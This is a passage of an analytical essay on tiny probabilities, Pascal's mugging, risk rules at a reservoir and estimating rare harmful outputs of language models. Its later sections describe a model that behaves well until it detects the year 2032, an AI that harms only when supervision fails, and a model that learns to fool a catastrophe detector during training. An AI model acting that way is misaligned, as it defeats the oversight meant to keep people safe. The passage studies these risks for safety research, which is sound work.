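Russell's figures do fit a prior centred on 10⁻²⁰:

| Pascal's estimate | Correction if the prior is centred on 10⁻¹⁶ | Correction if it is centred on 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Divide by 9 | Divide by 5,400 |
| 10⁻¹² | Multiply by 2.6 | Divide by 220 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | Multiply by 910,000 | Multiply by 1,500 |

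Whether an estimate of 10⁻¹² should be corrected up or down depends on the prior, and it is hard to see what evidence Pascal could use to determine which prior is right.

This also weakens Russell's more general claim that people who fund speculative projects should scale down the projects' expected values. His reason is that if Pascal is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, his estimates will be too high on average, since the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 times the middle figure. But a funder knows the estimate, not the true probability, and under the prior centred on 10⁻¹⁶, an estimate of 10⁻¹² is too low on average.

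Both priors imply, oddly, that Pascal should be more willing to pay muggers who seem especially dishonest, because a surprisingly low probability estimate is probably too low. Neither prior protects him from a large enough offer, since any correction is finite and the mugger can always promise more. Russell therefore separates the practical problem that people misjudge small probabilities from the theoretical problem that would remain even if they judged them perfectly.

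In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk uses an example to explain why people are reluctant to gamble on tiny chances of saving enormous numbers of lives. A reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is an expected 1.25 lives. If the expert's figure has a margin of error of 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so a donor cannot be confident that the donation is better than saving one life for certain. This uncertainty doesn't give someone maximising expected value a reason to refuse, because if the error is equally likely to be in either direction, the average is still 1.25.

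### The case for accepting the gamble

Suppose the probabilities are exact. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite good is large enough that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the sure good. Maximising expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, but Wilkinson argues for it from weaker premises.

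*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates one such argument with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then one with a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its current value. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than a 10⁻²¹ chance of working.

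The argument's first premise is that a large enough increase in a reward can always make up for some slight reduction in its probability. The second is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who accepts both must prefer the last ticket to the first. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that deny the first premise timid and theories that accept the conclusion reckless, and they find both unpalatable.

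Kowalczyk argues for fanaticism about rescues without using a long series of trades. A captain can head for a small island with one person on it, which the ship is certain to reach, or for a large island with four people on it, which the ship has a one-in-three chance of reaching.

1. Suppose the captain does not know who is where, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Each then has a 1/5 chance of rescue if the captain heads for the small island and a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance if the captain heads for the large one. The large island is better for everyone, so it is the better choice.
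2. Now suppose the captain knows who is where. The same numbers of people survive with the same probabilities, and it does not matter which people they are.
3. The large island is therefore still the better choice.

The argument applies to any chance of reaching the large island, however small, provided that enough people live there. Someone who discounts small chances would have to reject one of these steps, which is hard to do. The first step is only that an action is better if it gives every person a better chance of survival.

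But recklessness also conflicts with principles that are hard to give up. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, so a person with unbounded utility would swap any prize they won for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory, including those that do not use expected utility, either has a similar problem or sometimes ranks an option below another that never turns out better. Given weak further assumptions, a reckless person also prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. A reckless civilisation might therefore keep spending its resources on looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia, even if it thought infinite value almost certainly impossible.

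### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and Bradley Monton defended a version of this in 2019. Monton's argument, which concerns true probabilities, is that maximising expected value works well over enough repetitions, but people live only once. If Pascal met a mugger every day for 80 years, and each had a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, his chance of ever receiving a reward would be about 3 in a trillion. Wilkinson replies that this argument is less persuasive in ethics, where many people make such choices and how well the world goes depends on all their choices.

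Nicholas Smith argues that people with limited time cannot work out probabilities exactly, so a sensible rule must tolerate small errors. He concludes that if one may ignore outcomes with probability zero, one may also ignore those with a probability below some small ε. Wilkinson objects that the same tolerance would then extend to 2ε, 3ε and eventually every probability. A further weakness is that someone who cannot distinguish a probability from zero cannot distinguish it from ε either, and ε multiplied by a large enough loss is still a large expected loss.

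Even with exact probabilities, which risks fall below a threshold for being ignored depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. An Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, *Pascal's mugging*, notes that a 1 in 100 risk of human extinction per century is a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute. A threshold of one in a million would allow one to ignore the per-minute risk but not the per-century risk. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) adds that people who ignore unlikely events cannot distinguish a small risk from a much smaller one, or a bad outcome from a far worse one that is equally unlikely.

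Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which they call tail discounting. For each option, it sets aside the best outcomes that together have a probability below the threshold, does the same for the worst, and compares the expected values of what remains. It uses the outcomes set aside only to break ties. Grouping outcomes by how good they are avoids the problem of dividing possibilities.

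Tail discounting still makes the threshold far too important. It implies that creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. It also doesn't rule out long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough reward is still better than any sure good. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind leads to either verdicts much like those of fanaticism or circular preferences.

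Wilkinson thinks the intuition behind discounting is unreliable, citing studies in which people treated a 1% risk as no risk. In one, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a safe one. This seems a good reason to distrust the intuition at 1%, but a weaker reason to distrust it at 10⁻¹⁶.

### Bounded utility

If utility cannot exceed some limit B, a reward with probability *p* is worth at most *p*B. Suppose Pascal's utility limit is a million times the value of his wallet. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, no promise is worth more than a ten-billionth of the wallet. Even if his estimate were a billion times too low, the best possible offer would be worth only a tenth of the wallet. To refuse, he only needs to judge that the true probability is below one in a million, which is far easier than judging whether it is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁹.

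Beckstead and Thomas object that a limit on how good an outcome can be makes people care too little about large differences. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life is already close to the limit, and two gambles depend on a coin toss. On heads, the first gives 10¹⁰ happy years and the second gives 10⁸⁰. On tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. A person with this limit prefers the first gamble, because avoiding one second of misery matters more to them than the extra happy years.

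The value of an action may also depend on events it cannot affect. If enough good things have happened in distant galaxies, total value is close to its limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people adds almost nothing. One could apply the limit only to what one's own action changes, but Beckstead and Thomas note that this has problems too. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends an argument of this type against recent criticism and considers it perhaps the most compelling case for fanaticism at first sight.

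A limit can even encourage long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past but cannot rule out that their ancestors falsified them. If the records are true, the world is already nearly as good as it can be, so a modest benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. If they are false, there is more room for improvement. The best action may therefore be one that helps only a few people, and only if the records are false.

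It may also be hard to keep utility bounded. Suppose someone gives a little credence to a theory on which value is unbounded, and combines all the theories by expected utility. Suppose also that they prefer one option to another whenever every theory ranks it at least as high and some theory ranks it higher. Beckstead and Thomas show that the combined utility is then a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, which is unbounded if any of them is. They add that this may be a reason to combine theories differently.

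### The harm rule's bound

An operator who minimises the probability of harm has a bounded utility function, because every outcome has a utility of either 0 or 1. An event with probability *p* can therefore change the expected utility of an action by at most *p*. Suppose a stranger tells the reservoir operator that filling the reservoir will release a curse causing a loss of 10¹⁸, and the operator gives this a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The expected value of filling drops from 20 to −80, which moves filling from first place to last. Its probability of harm rises only from 2% to 2.00000000000001%, so the ranking by probability of harm stays the same. Even if the estimate were a billion times too low, the probability of harm would rise by only one in 10 million.

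The bound limits the effect of a huge loss, but it doesn't prevent a tiny probability from determining a choice. If two options have the same flood risk and the stranger threatens a curse on one of them, the harm rule selects the other, however much more it costs. A threat to flood one cellar would have the same effect if a flooded cellar counts as harm. Someone who weighs the probability of harm against benefits, as in Markowitz's function with a fixed penalty, can ignore both threats.

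The bound also has a considerable drawback, because the harm rule ignores the size of a loss, as it did with the upstream barrier. Suppose one repair to the dam has a one-in-a-million chance of flooding a cellar, at a loss of 10, and another has the same chance of destroying the valley, at a loss of 10 million. Their expected losses are 0.00001 and 10, but the harm rule rates the repairs equally. Barrington makes the same complaint, among others, about discounting. Unlike discounting, though, the harm rule distinguishes a small risk from a smaller one.

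The operator could use a finer bounded utility that counts losses at their full size up to 100 million and treats anything larger as 100 million. The two repairs would still have expected losses of 0.00001 and 10, and the stranger's curse would add at most 10⁻⁸ to the expected loss from filling. This utility seems better than the harm rule for any operator who can estimate losses even roughly.

A limit on how bad an outcome can be does mean treating all losses above it alike. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in an earlier version of their paper, consider a coin toss that makes 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year on heads and gives one person an enjoyable day on tails. If that much suffering is already close to the limit, it would be better to let 10⁸⁰ people suffer on heads to give the one person a second enjoyable day on tails. They find a limit on badness even less plausible than a limit on goodness,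 since further suffering does not seem to matter less as it accumulates. The objection is serious for a general theory of value, but it matters much less at a reservoir, where the operator can set the limit at the loss of everyone and everything downstream.

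## How estimation error misleads a minimiser of harm probability

The harm rule is in some ways less vulnerable to poor estimates than expected value, mostly because it ignores the size of losses. It also needs only one probability for each option, whereas expected value needs the probability and value of every outcome. But the harm rule selects the option with the lowest risk estimate, and a very low estimate is often low because somebody made a mistake.

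### Error bounds for the two rules

Suppose every estimated probability of harm is within *e* of the true one.

1. Let *c* be the option with the lowest estimate and *b* the option with the lowest true risk.
2. The true risk of *c* is at most its estimate plus *e*.
3. The estimate for *c* is no higher than the estimate for *b*, which is at most the true risk of *b* plus *e*.
4. The true risk of *c* is therefore at most 2*e* above the lowest available.

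For expected value, the comparable assumption is that each option's estimated probabilities are within *e* of the true ones in total variation, meaning that the estimated probability of any set of outcomes is off by at most *e*. The most damaging error of this size moves a probability of *e* from the best outcome to the worst, which changes the expected value by *e* times the range (the gap between the best and worst values). By the same four steps, the chosen option's expected value is below the best option's by at most 2*e* times the range.

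If *e* is 0.1 percentage points at the reservoir, the harm rule adds at most 0.2 percentage points of flood risk. Values there range from −99,995 to 40, so a maximiser of expected value could lose up to about 200 units. The four expected values in the table differ by at most 65, so that limit doesn't help in choosing between them.

However, this comparison unfairly favours the harm rule, whose bound is smaller only because the rule ignores the size of losses. Its utilities are all 0 or 1, so their range is 1. Dividing each bound by the range of its utilities gives 2*e* for both rules.

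One advantage of minimising the probability of harm is that only that probability has to be accurate. A rainfall model that confuses small floods with large ones can still give the right probability of a flood.

The reservoir's own figures favour expected value. If each option can lead only to the two outcomes listed for it, an error of up to 0.1 percentage points leaves these possibilities:

| Option | True probability of flood | True expected value |
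|---|---|---|
| Hold the level | 0% to 0.2% | −2 to 0 |
| Raise it slightly | 0.1% to 0.3% | 7 to 9 |
| Fill it | 1.9% to 2.1% | 19 to 21 |
| Rely on the barrier | 0% to 0.15% | −145 to 5 |

The harm rule still excludes filling but cannot rank the other three options. Filling has the highest expected value whatever the errors are. The general bound of 200 is much looser because it allows for outcomes missing from an option's row. If filling had an unsuspected 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 100,000, its expected value would drop from 20 to about −80. The operator can rely on expected value here only if the list of outcomes is complete.

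An error of 0.1 percentage points is twice the size of an estimated risk of 0.05%. For small probabilities, it is more natural to assume that each estimate is within a factor of *k* of the true risk. The option with the lowest estimated risk then has a true risk at most *k*² times the lowest available. That limit is nine times if *k* is 3, and a million times if *k* is 1,000.

If debris can jam both of the barrier's gates, an operator who follows the harm rule could face a flood risk of 1%, ten times that of holding the level. A maximiser of expected value had already rejected the barrier. But an error in the estimate for filling would hurt only the maximiser. Each rule is most vulnerable to errors that make the options it favours look better than they are. The harm rule favours options with very small estimated probabilities of harm, and those estimates can be too low by enormous factors.

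### The lowest of several risk estimates

The optimizer's curse can make the lowest risk estimate far too low. Suppose ten options each have a true flood risk of 1%, and their estimates have independent errors that are normal on a base-10 logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of the estimates then lie between 0.32% and 3.2%. The lowest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero, or 0.77 on this scale, so the lowest estimate is typically near 0.17%, about a sixth of the true risk.

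| Number of options | Typical lowest estimate, error of half a power of ten | Typical lowest estimate, error of one power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.029% |
| 100 | 0.056% | 0.0031% |

These are averages on the logarithmic scale. A village that relies on the figure of 0.17% may decide not to build a flood wall.

Unequal errors can also lead to a worse choice, as they did with the boxes of coins. Suppose engineers have studied one option thoroughly and know that its risk is 0.5%. Nine others each have a true risk of 1%, but their estimates have an error of half a power of ten. At least one of the nine estimates will be below 0.5% about 94% of the time, so an operator who picks the option with the lowest estimate will nearly always choose one with twice the risk of the well-studied option.

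### A ranking of existential risks

People who rank threats in order to decide which to prevent look for the highest probability, so for them the curse exaggerates the risk. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, a blog post with a simulation, applies this to rankings of threats that might wipe out humanity. The simulation works as follows:

1. It draws 100 threats whose true probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 2, starting at one in 10 million. Under this law, threats at least ten times as probable are ten times as rare.
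2. It multiplies each probability by a random error that is normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. About 68% of the estimates are therefore within a factor of 100 of the truth. It rounds any estimate above 100% down to 100%.
3. It selects the threat with the highest estimate and compares the estimate with the truth.

Over several thousand runs, the median exaggeration was a factor of 60,000. The top threat typically appeared to have a probability of about 1% when its true probability was about one in a million.

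titotal chose a power law because many natural and human dangers, such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks, roughly follow one. But those laws compare small earthquakes with large ones, whereas the model compares different kinds of threat. There are no data on how often humanity goes extinct, and the post warns that the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower.

The power law has little effect on the result. If all 100 threats were equally likely, the largest of the 100 errors would still exaggerate the top estimate by a median factor of about 80,000. True differences between the threats reduce this to 60,000. The size of the errors matters far more. If their standard deviation were one power of ten instead of two, the factor would be only about 300, even for equally likely threats.

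titotal based the larger figure on how widely experts disagree, and notes that their actual errors may be larger still. On the other hand, the simulated researcher reports each noisy estimate as it stands. Experts who start from a low prior for extinction, and let a weak argument move them only part of the way, would exaggerate less. The model makes a good case for distrusting the top of such a list, but a weak one for dividing it by 60,000.

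### When the argument itself is wrong

The simulated errors are equally likely to be high or low on the logarithmic scale. When experts calculate that something is almost impossible, mistakes are much more likely to have made the figure too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

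P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes one in a million, so the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument was probably flawed.

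A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- A calculation can contain a slip. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.
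- A model can leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.
- The underlying theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The safety case did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. It relied partly on the Earth's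 long survival, but anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived.

Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable risk for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and a disaster occurs must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They stress that these figures are illustrative, but see no good reason to assume that this last probability is so low.

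*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the law. Physicists had published no odds of a black-hole disaster at the collider, but one of them had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is that low, the figure hardly matters, and a court needs to know how likely the argument behind it is to be wrong.

The formula's weak point is the probability of catastrophe given a flaw in the argument, which nobody knows how to estimate. Many flaws don't change the conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the Brookhaven argument, their limit on the risk, one in a trillion a year, was lower than the earlier one. A critic could reasonably put the probability of catastrophe given a flaw far below 1 in 1,000.

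Ord and colleagues reply to several other objections. Doubt about an argument could in principle lower the risk as well as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Safety arguments can still be useful despite this doubt. If a second argument also gives one in a billion, and its flaws are independent of the first argument's, both fail only one time in a million, which reduces the total risk in the example to about 2 in a billion. No argument that dropping a pencil is safe is infallible, but the formula does not forbid dropping one, because not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world.

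Correcting for a possible flaw doesn't change the harm rule's ranking if the flaw adds the same risk to every option. The ranking can change when one option depends on a more doubtful argument. At the reservoir, suppose there is a probability *q* that debris always jams both gates together, so that the barrier fails in 1% of seasons instead of 0.05%. The corrected risk is 0.05% × (1 − *q*) + 1% × *q*. Once *q* is above about 5.3%, this exceeds the 0.1% risk of holding the level, and the harm rule favours holding.

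### Quantiles and tail averages

Operators can also estimate risk from past losses, as banks do with two common measures. Value at risk is a quantile, such as the loss that a bank exceeds on only 1% of days. Expected shortfall is a tail average, such as the average loss on the worst 1% of days. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, studied how much these estimates change when the data change slightly. They found that quantile estimates are generally robust, but tail averages are not, because a single extreme loss can move the average by any amount.

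Suppose a reservoir has records of losses over 1,000 seasons. For the worst 1% of seasons, the value at risk is the eleventh worst loss, which is 900, and the expected shortfall is the average of the ten worst, which is 1,000. If one of those ten losses was really 100,000 instead of 1,000, the value at risk is still 900, but the expected shortfall rises to 10,900. If it was a million, the expected shortfall is 100,900.

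The probability of harm resembles the quantile, except that the loss is fixed and the probability of exceeding it is estimated. Changing one of the 1,000 seasons changes that estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however large the loss was. Expected loss, like the tail average, can change by any amount if one season's loss is large enough.

The quantile's stability is useful if the extreme figure came from a clerk typing too many zeros, but if a barrier really failed, the quantile does not reflect the most important fact in the records.

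Cont and colleagues also found that robustness conflicts with subadditivity, the requirement that the risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose two independent reservoirs each have a 0.7% chance per season of a flood that costs 1,000. Each has a 99% value at risk of 0, because the chance of a flood is below 1%. The chance of at least one flood is 1.4%, so the value at risk for the pair is 1,000, but an owner who checks each reservoir separately would report no risk.

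### Harm that has not happened yet

Records are even less helpful when they contain no harm. If the true probability of a flood is *p*, the chance of *n* seasons without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

This is a case of the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) applies the method to AI systems. After a thousand seasons without a flood, the operator can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 0.3% per season. To lower that limit to the barrier's estimated 0.05%, the operator would need 6,000 flood-free seasons in an unchanging climate.

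Two options with clean records both have an observed harm frequency of zero, so the harm rule ranks them equally. If the operator compares upper limits instead, they will prefer the option with the longer record, even if it is no safer. A clean record also limits expected loss much less tightly than it limits the probability of harm. After a thousand clean seasons, the barrier's expected loss could still be as high as 300 a season.

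Language models are easier to test than reservoirs because one can run them repeatedly on the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round their safety training. They first generated one answer per request by choosing the most probable token (a word or part of a word) at each step. They then drew 10,000 random answers per request, and an automated judge decided which were harmful.

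| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can also change which model looks safer. The larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 answers per request. Such rare answers matter when people use a model heavily, because at a million requests a day, a probability of one in a million means an average of one harmful answer daily. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour not seen during development is likely to become prominent in use.

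Drawing 10,000 answers for every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each counts as 1/2,000 of an answer, so the estimate for the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would find no harmful answer in 500 tries about 95% of the time.

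The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Its estimates are unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can. But if the unsafe version almost never produces a particular kind of harm, most estimates will miss that harm. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the request, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

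### Proven lower bounds for language models

Nazeri and colleagues replace the estimate with a guaranteed lower bound. They treat a model's possible answers to one request as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

1. A search explores the branches that seem most likely to become harmful, judging by their probability and by whether the model's activations resemble those for known harmful answers.
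2. When a partial answer is already harmful, the search stops there and adds the probability of reaching it to a running total. Every continuation counts as harmful too.
3. The total covers only the harmful branches that the search has found, so it can never exceed the true probability.

The search relies on heuristics and has no guarantee of its own, but its mistakes can only make the bound too low, so the bound still holds. This guarantee depends on the definition of harm, which in three of the four experiments was just whether an answer contained certain words.

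With 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harm in any of the experiments, so its lower bound on the probability of harm was zero. For one request to a small Llama model, the search proved that this probability was at least 6 in 10 million, but the upper limit from sampling was still about 5%, roughly 80,000 times as high. For a request to Phi-4, the best lower bound was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The upper limit was over 25% because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about a dozen complete answers.

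A positive lower bound proves that a model is not perfectly safe, but minimising the probability of harm also requires upper bounds. Phi-4's lower bound is smaller than Llama's, but this doesn't show that Phi-4 is safer, even setting aside the difference in requests. The search may have missed more of Phi-4's harmful answers. One option is provably safer than another only if its upper bound is below the other's lower bound, and here the intervals overlap almost completely.

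### Estimating risk from a network's structure

Some harms may be too rare for any search to find. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives the example of an AI system that tries to do harm only in the few cases where human supervision will fail. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Such failures are rare in testing but can become common once conditions change.

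Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state this as a precise problem. The task is to estimate the probability that a given model's output has some property, over a given distribution of inputs, even when random sampling would never find a case. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarises their tests, which estimated the probability that a model with one, two or four layers would produce a particular next token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each estimation method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model.

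"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's activations and uses it to calculate the probability of a rare output. One version of activation extrapolation splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples give over 4 billion artificial activations. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

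The Alignment Research Center still prefers to develop activation methods, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the harm. Its example is a model that calculates a scrambled code called a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but one can easily estimate the code's probability by treating all codes as equally likely.

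The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* generalises this hope into the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for every type of network, some estimator does at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the network. With time for *n* runs of the network, the estimator's average squared error must be at most the variance of the output divided by *n*, which is what *n* random samples achieve. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition but roughly means that it works from the network's structure without relying on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

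An explanation could satisfy an early version of the principle just by containing the answer. The current version therefore requires accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

An estimator can match the accuracy of sampling and still give no warning of rare harm. Suppose the true probability is one in a billion and there is time for a million runs. The typical error of sampling is then about 3 in 100 million, but an estimator that always answers "zero" is off by only one in a billion. With *n* runs, this estimator matches or beats sampling for any harm rarer than 1 in *n*. The Alignment Research Center expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do far better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

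It illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect the catastrophe. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. But if the conditions actually always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. This is the same mistake as in the example of the two gates, on a larger scale.

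Results so far are for much simpler cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates the average output of a basic type of neural network more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. The method applies to wide networks with random weights, before any training. AIcrowd, which runs a public contest with the centre to improve the method, says it breaks down as networks get deeper.

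### Training a model against its estimated risk

ARC hopes to eventually use such an estimator in training. Developers would record structure as it forms in the model, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and adjust the model until the estimate is acceptably low. With importance sampling, this would amount to finding inputs that cause harm and training the model on them, as developers already do. A structural estimate could in principle also reduce harms that nobody has found an example of.

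Training against an estimate selects for errors in it, just as choosing the lowest of ten estimates does. The estimate can fall because the model has become safer or because the estimator now underestimates its risk by more. Suppose a developer could choose among a million models, each with a true risk of 1% and an independent estimation error of half a power of ten. The lowest estimate would typically be about 0.004%, but the model with that estimate would be no safer than the rest.

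Training may be worse than choosing at random from a list, because it makes many small changes that each lower the estimate. Suppose the three conditions for a catastrophe each occur in one case in a million, and in a tenth of those cases all three occur together. The true risk is one in 10 million, but an estimator that assumes independence gives 10⁻¹⁸. If training removes only the cases in which a condition occurs alone, the estimate falls to 10⁻²¹ while the true risk stays the same.

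The estimator therefore has to be accurate even on models that training has pushed towards the estimator's blind spots, and ARC accepts that it must be "adversarially robust". Studying the finished model may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and a trained network might hide dangerous structure in a similar way. The plan therefore involves watching the structure form during training. ARC admits that its ideas on this point are half-baked and that its researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

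Even with a perfect estimator, the plan would still need a definition of catastrophe. It relies on a catastrophe detector, a program that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, so the estimate is the probability that the detector will flag an output. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. Training would then lower the probability of detected harm without reducing the harm that the detector misses.

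The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that estimates need not be very accurate to be useful. A model only pretending to be safe should occasionally misjudge whether it is in a test, so its probability of catastrophe should be far higher than a harmless model's. A rough estimate could be enough to tell the two apart. The argument is plausible when developers estimate a model's risk once, but less so when they have trained the model to lower the estimate.

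ARC is willing to learn about the outside world from ordinary samples, on the grounds that nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to fool anyone. The same reasoning applies to the reservoir operator's rainfall model, because the model does not affect the rain. But a flood simulation does affect the dam's design if engineers keep revising the design until the simulation reports a low enough risk of flooding.

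## Maximising value under a cap on the probability of harm

An operator can also set a limit on risk and maximise value within it. The operator discards every action whose estimated probability of harm is above a risk cap *c*, and then takes the best of the rest:

choose the action *a* with the highest expected value among those with P(H | *a*) ≤ *c*

At the reservoir, as in the earlier comparison of rules, a cap of 0.5% leads to the slight rise.

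### Scheduling heating oil

Risk caps came into mathematical planning through the oil industry. Standard Oil of New Jersey had to schedule the production, storage and distribution of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) addressed this problem, and *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) set out the general method.

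The researchers had first treated the schedule as a game against nature, a worst-case rule. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that this attributed a "clairvoyant malevolence" to the weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but a cold enough winter could make that impossible, and the company had already failed to do so several times. The researchers therefore wanted a policy that would nearly always hold, and wrote it as a chance constraint, which requires a plan to meet a condition with at least a stated probability. For example, if the company must meet demand with a probability of at least 99%, the risk cap is 1%.

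A planner with several requirements can cap the probability of breaking each one (individual chance constraints) or the probability of breaking at least one (a joint chance constraint). If ten depots each have an independent 1% chance of running out of oil, the chance that at least one runs out is nearly 10%.

Neither kind of constraint accounts for how badly a plan fails. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner also counts the cost of correcting a failure, such as buying oil at short notice. It concludes that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". At the reservoir, the barrier's probability of harm is well below a cap of 0.5%, and the operator rejects it only because of its low expected value.

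### Actions that pass by mistake

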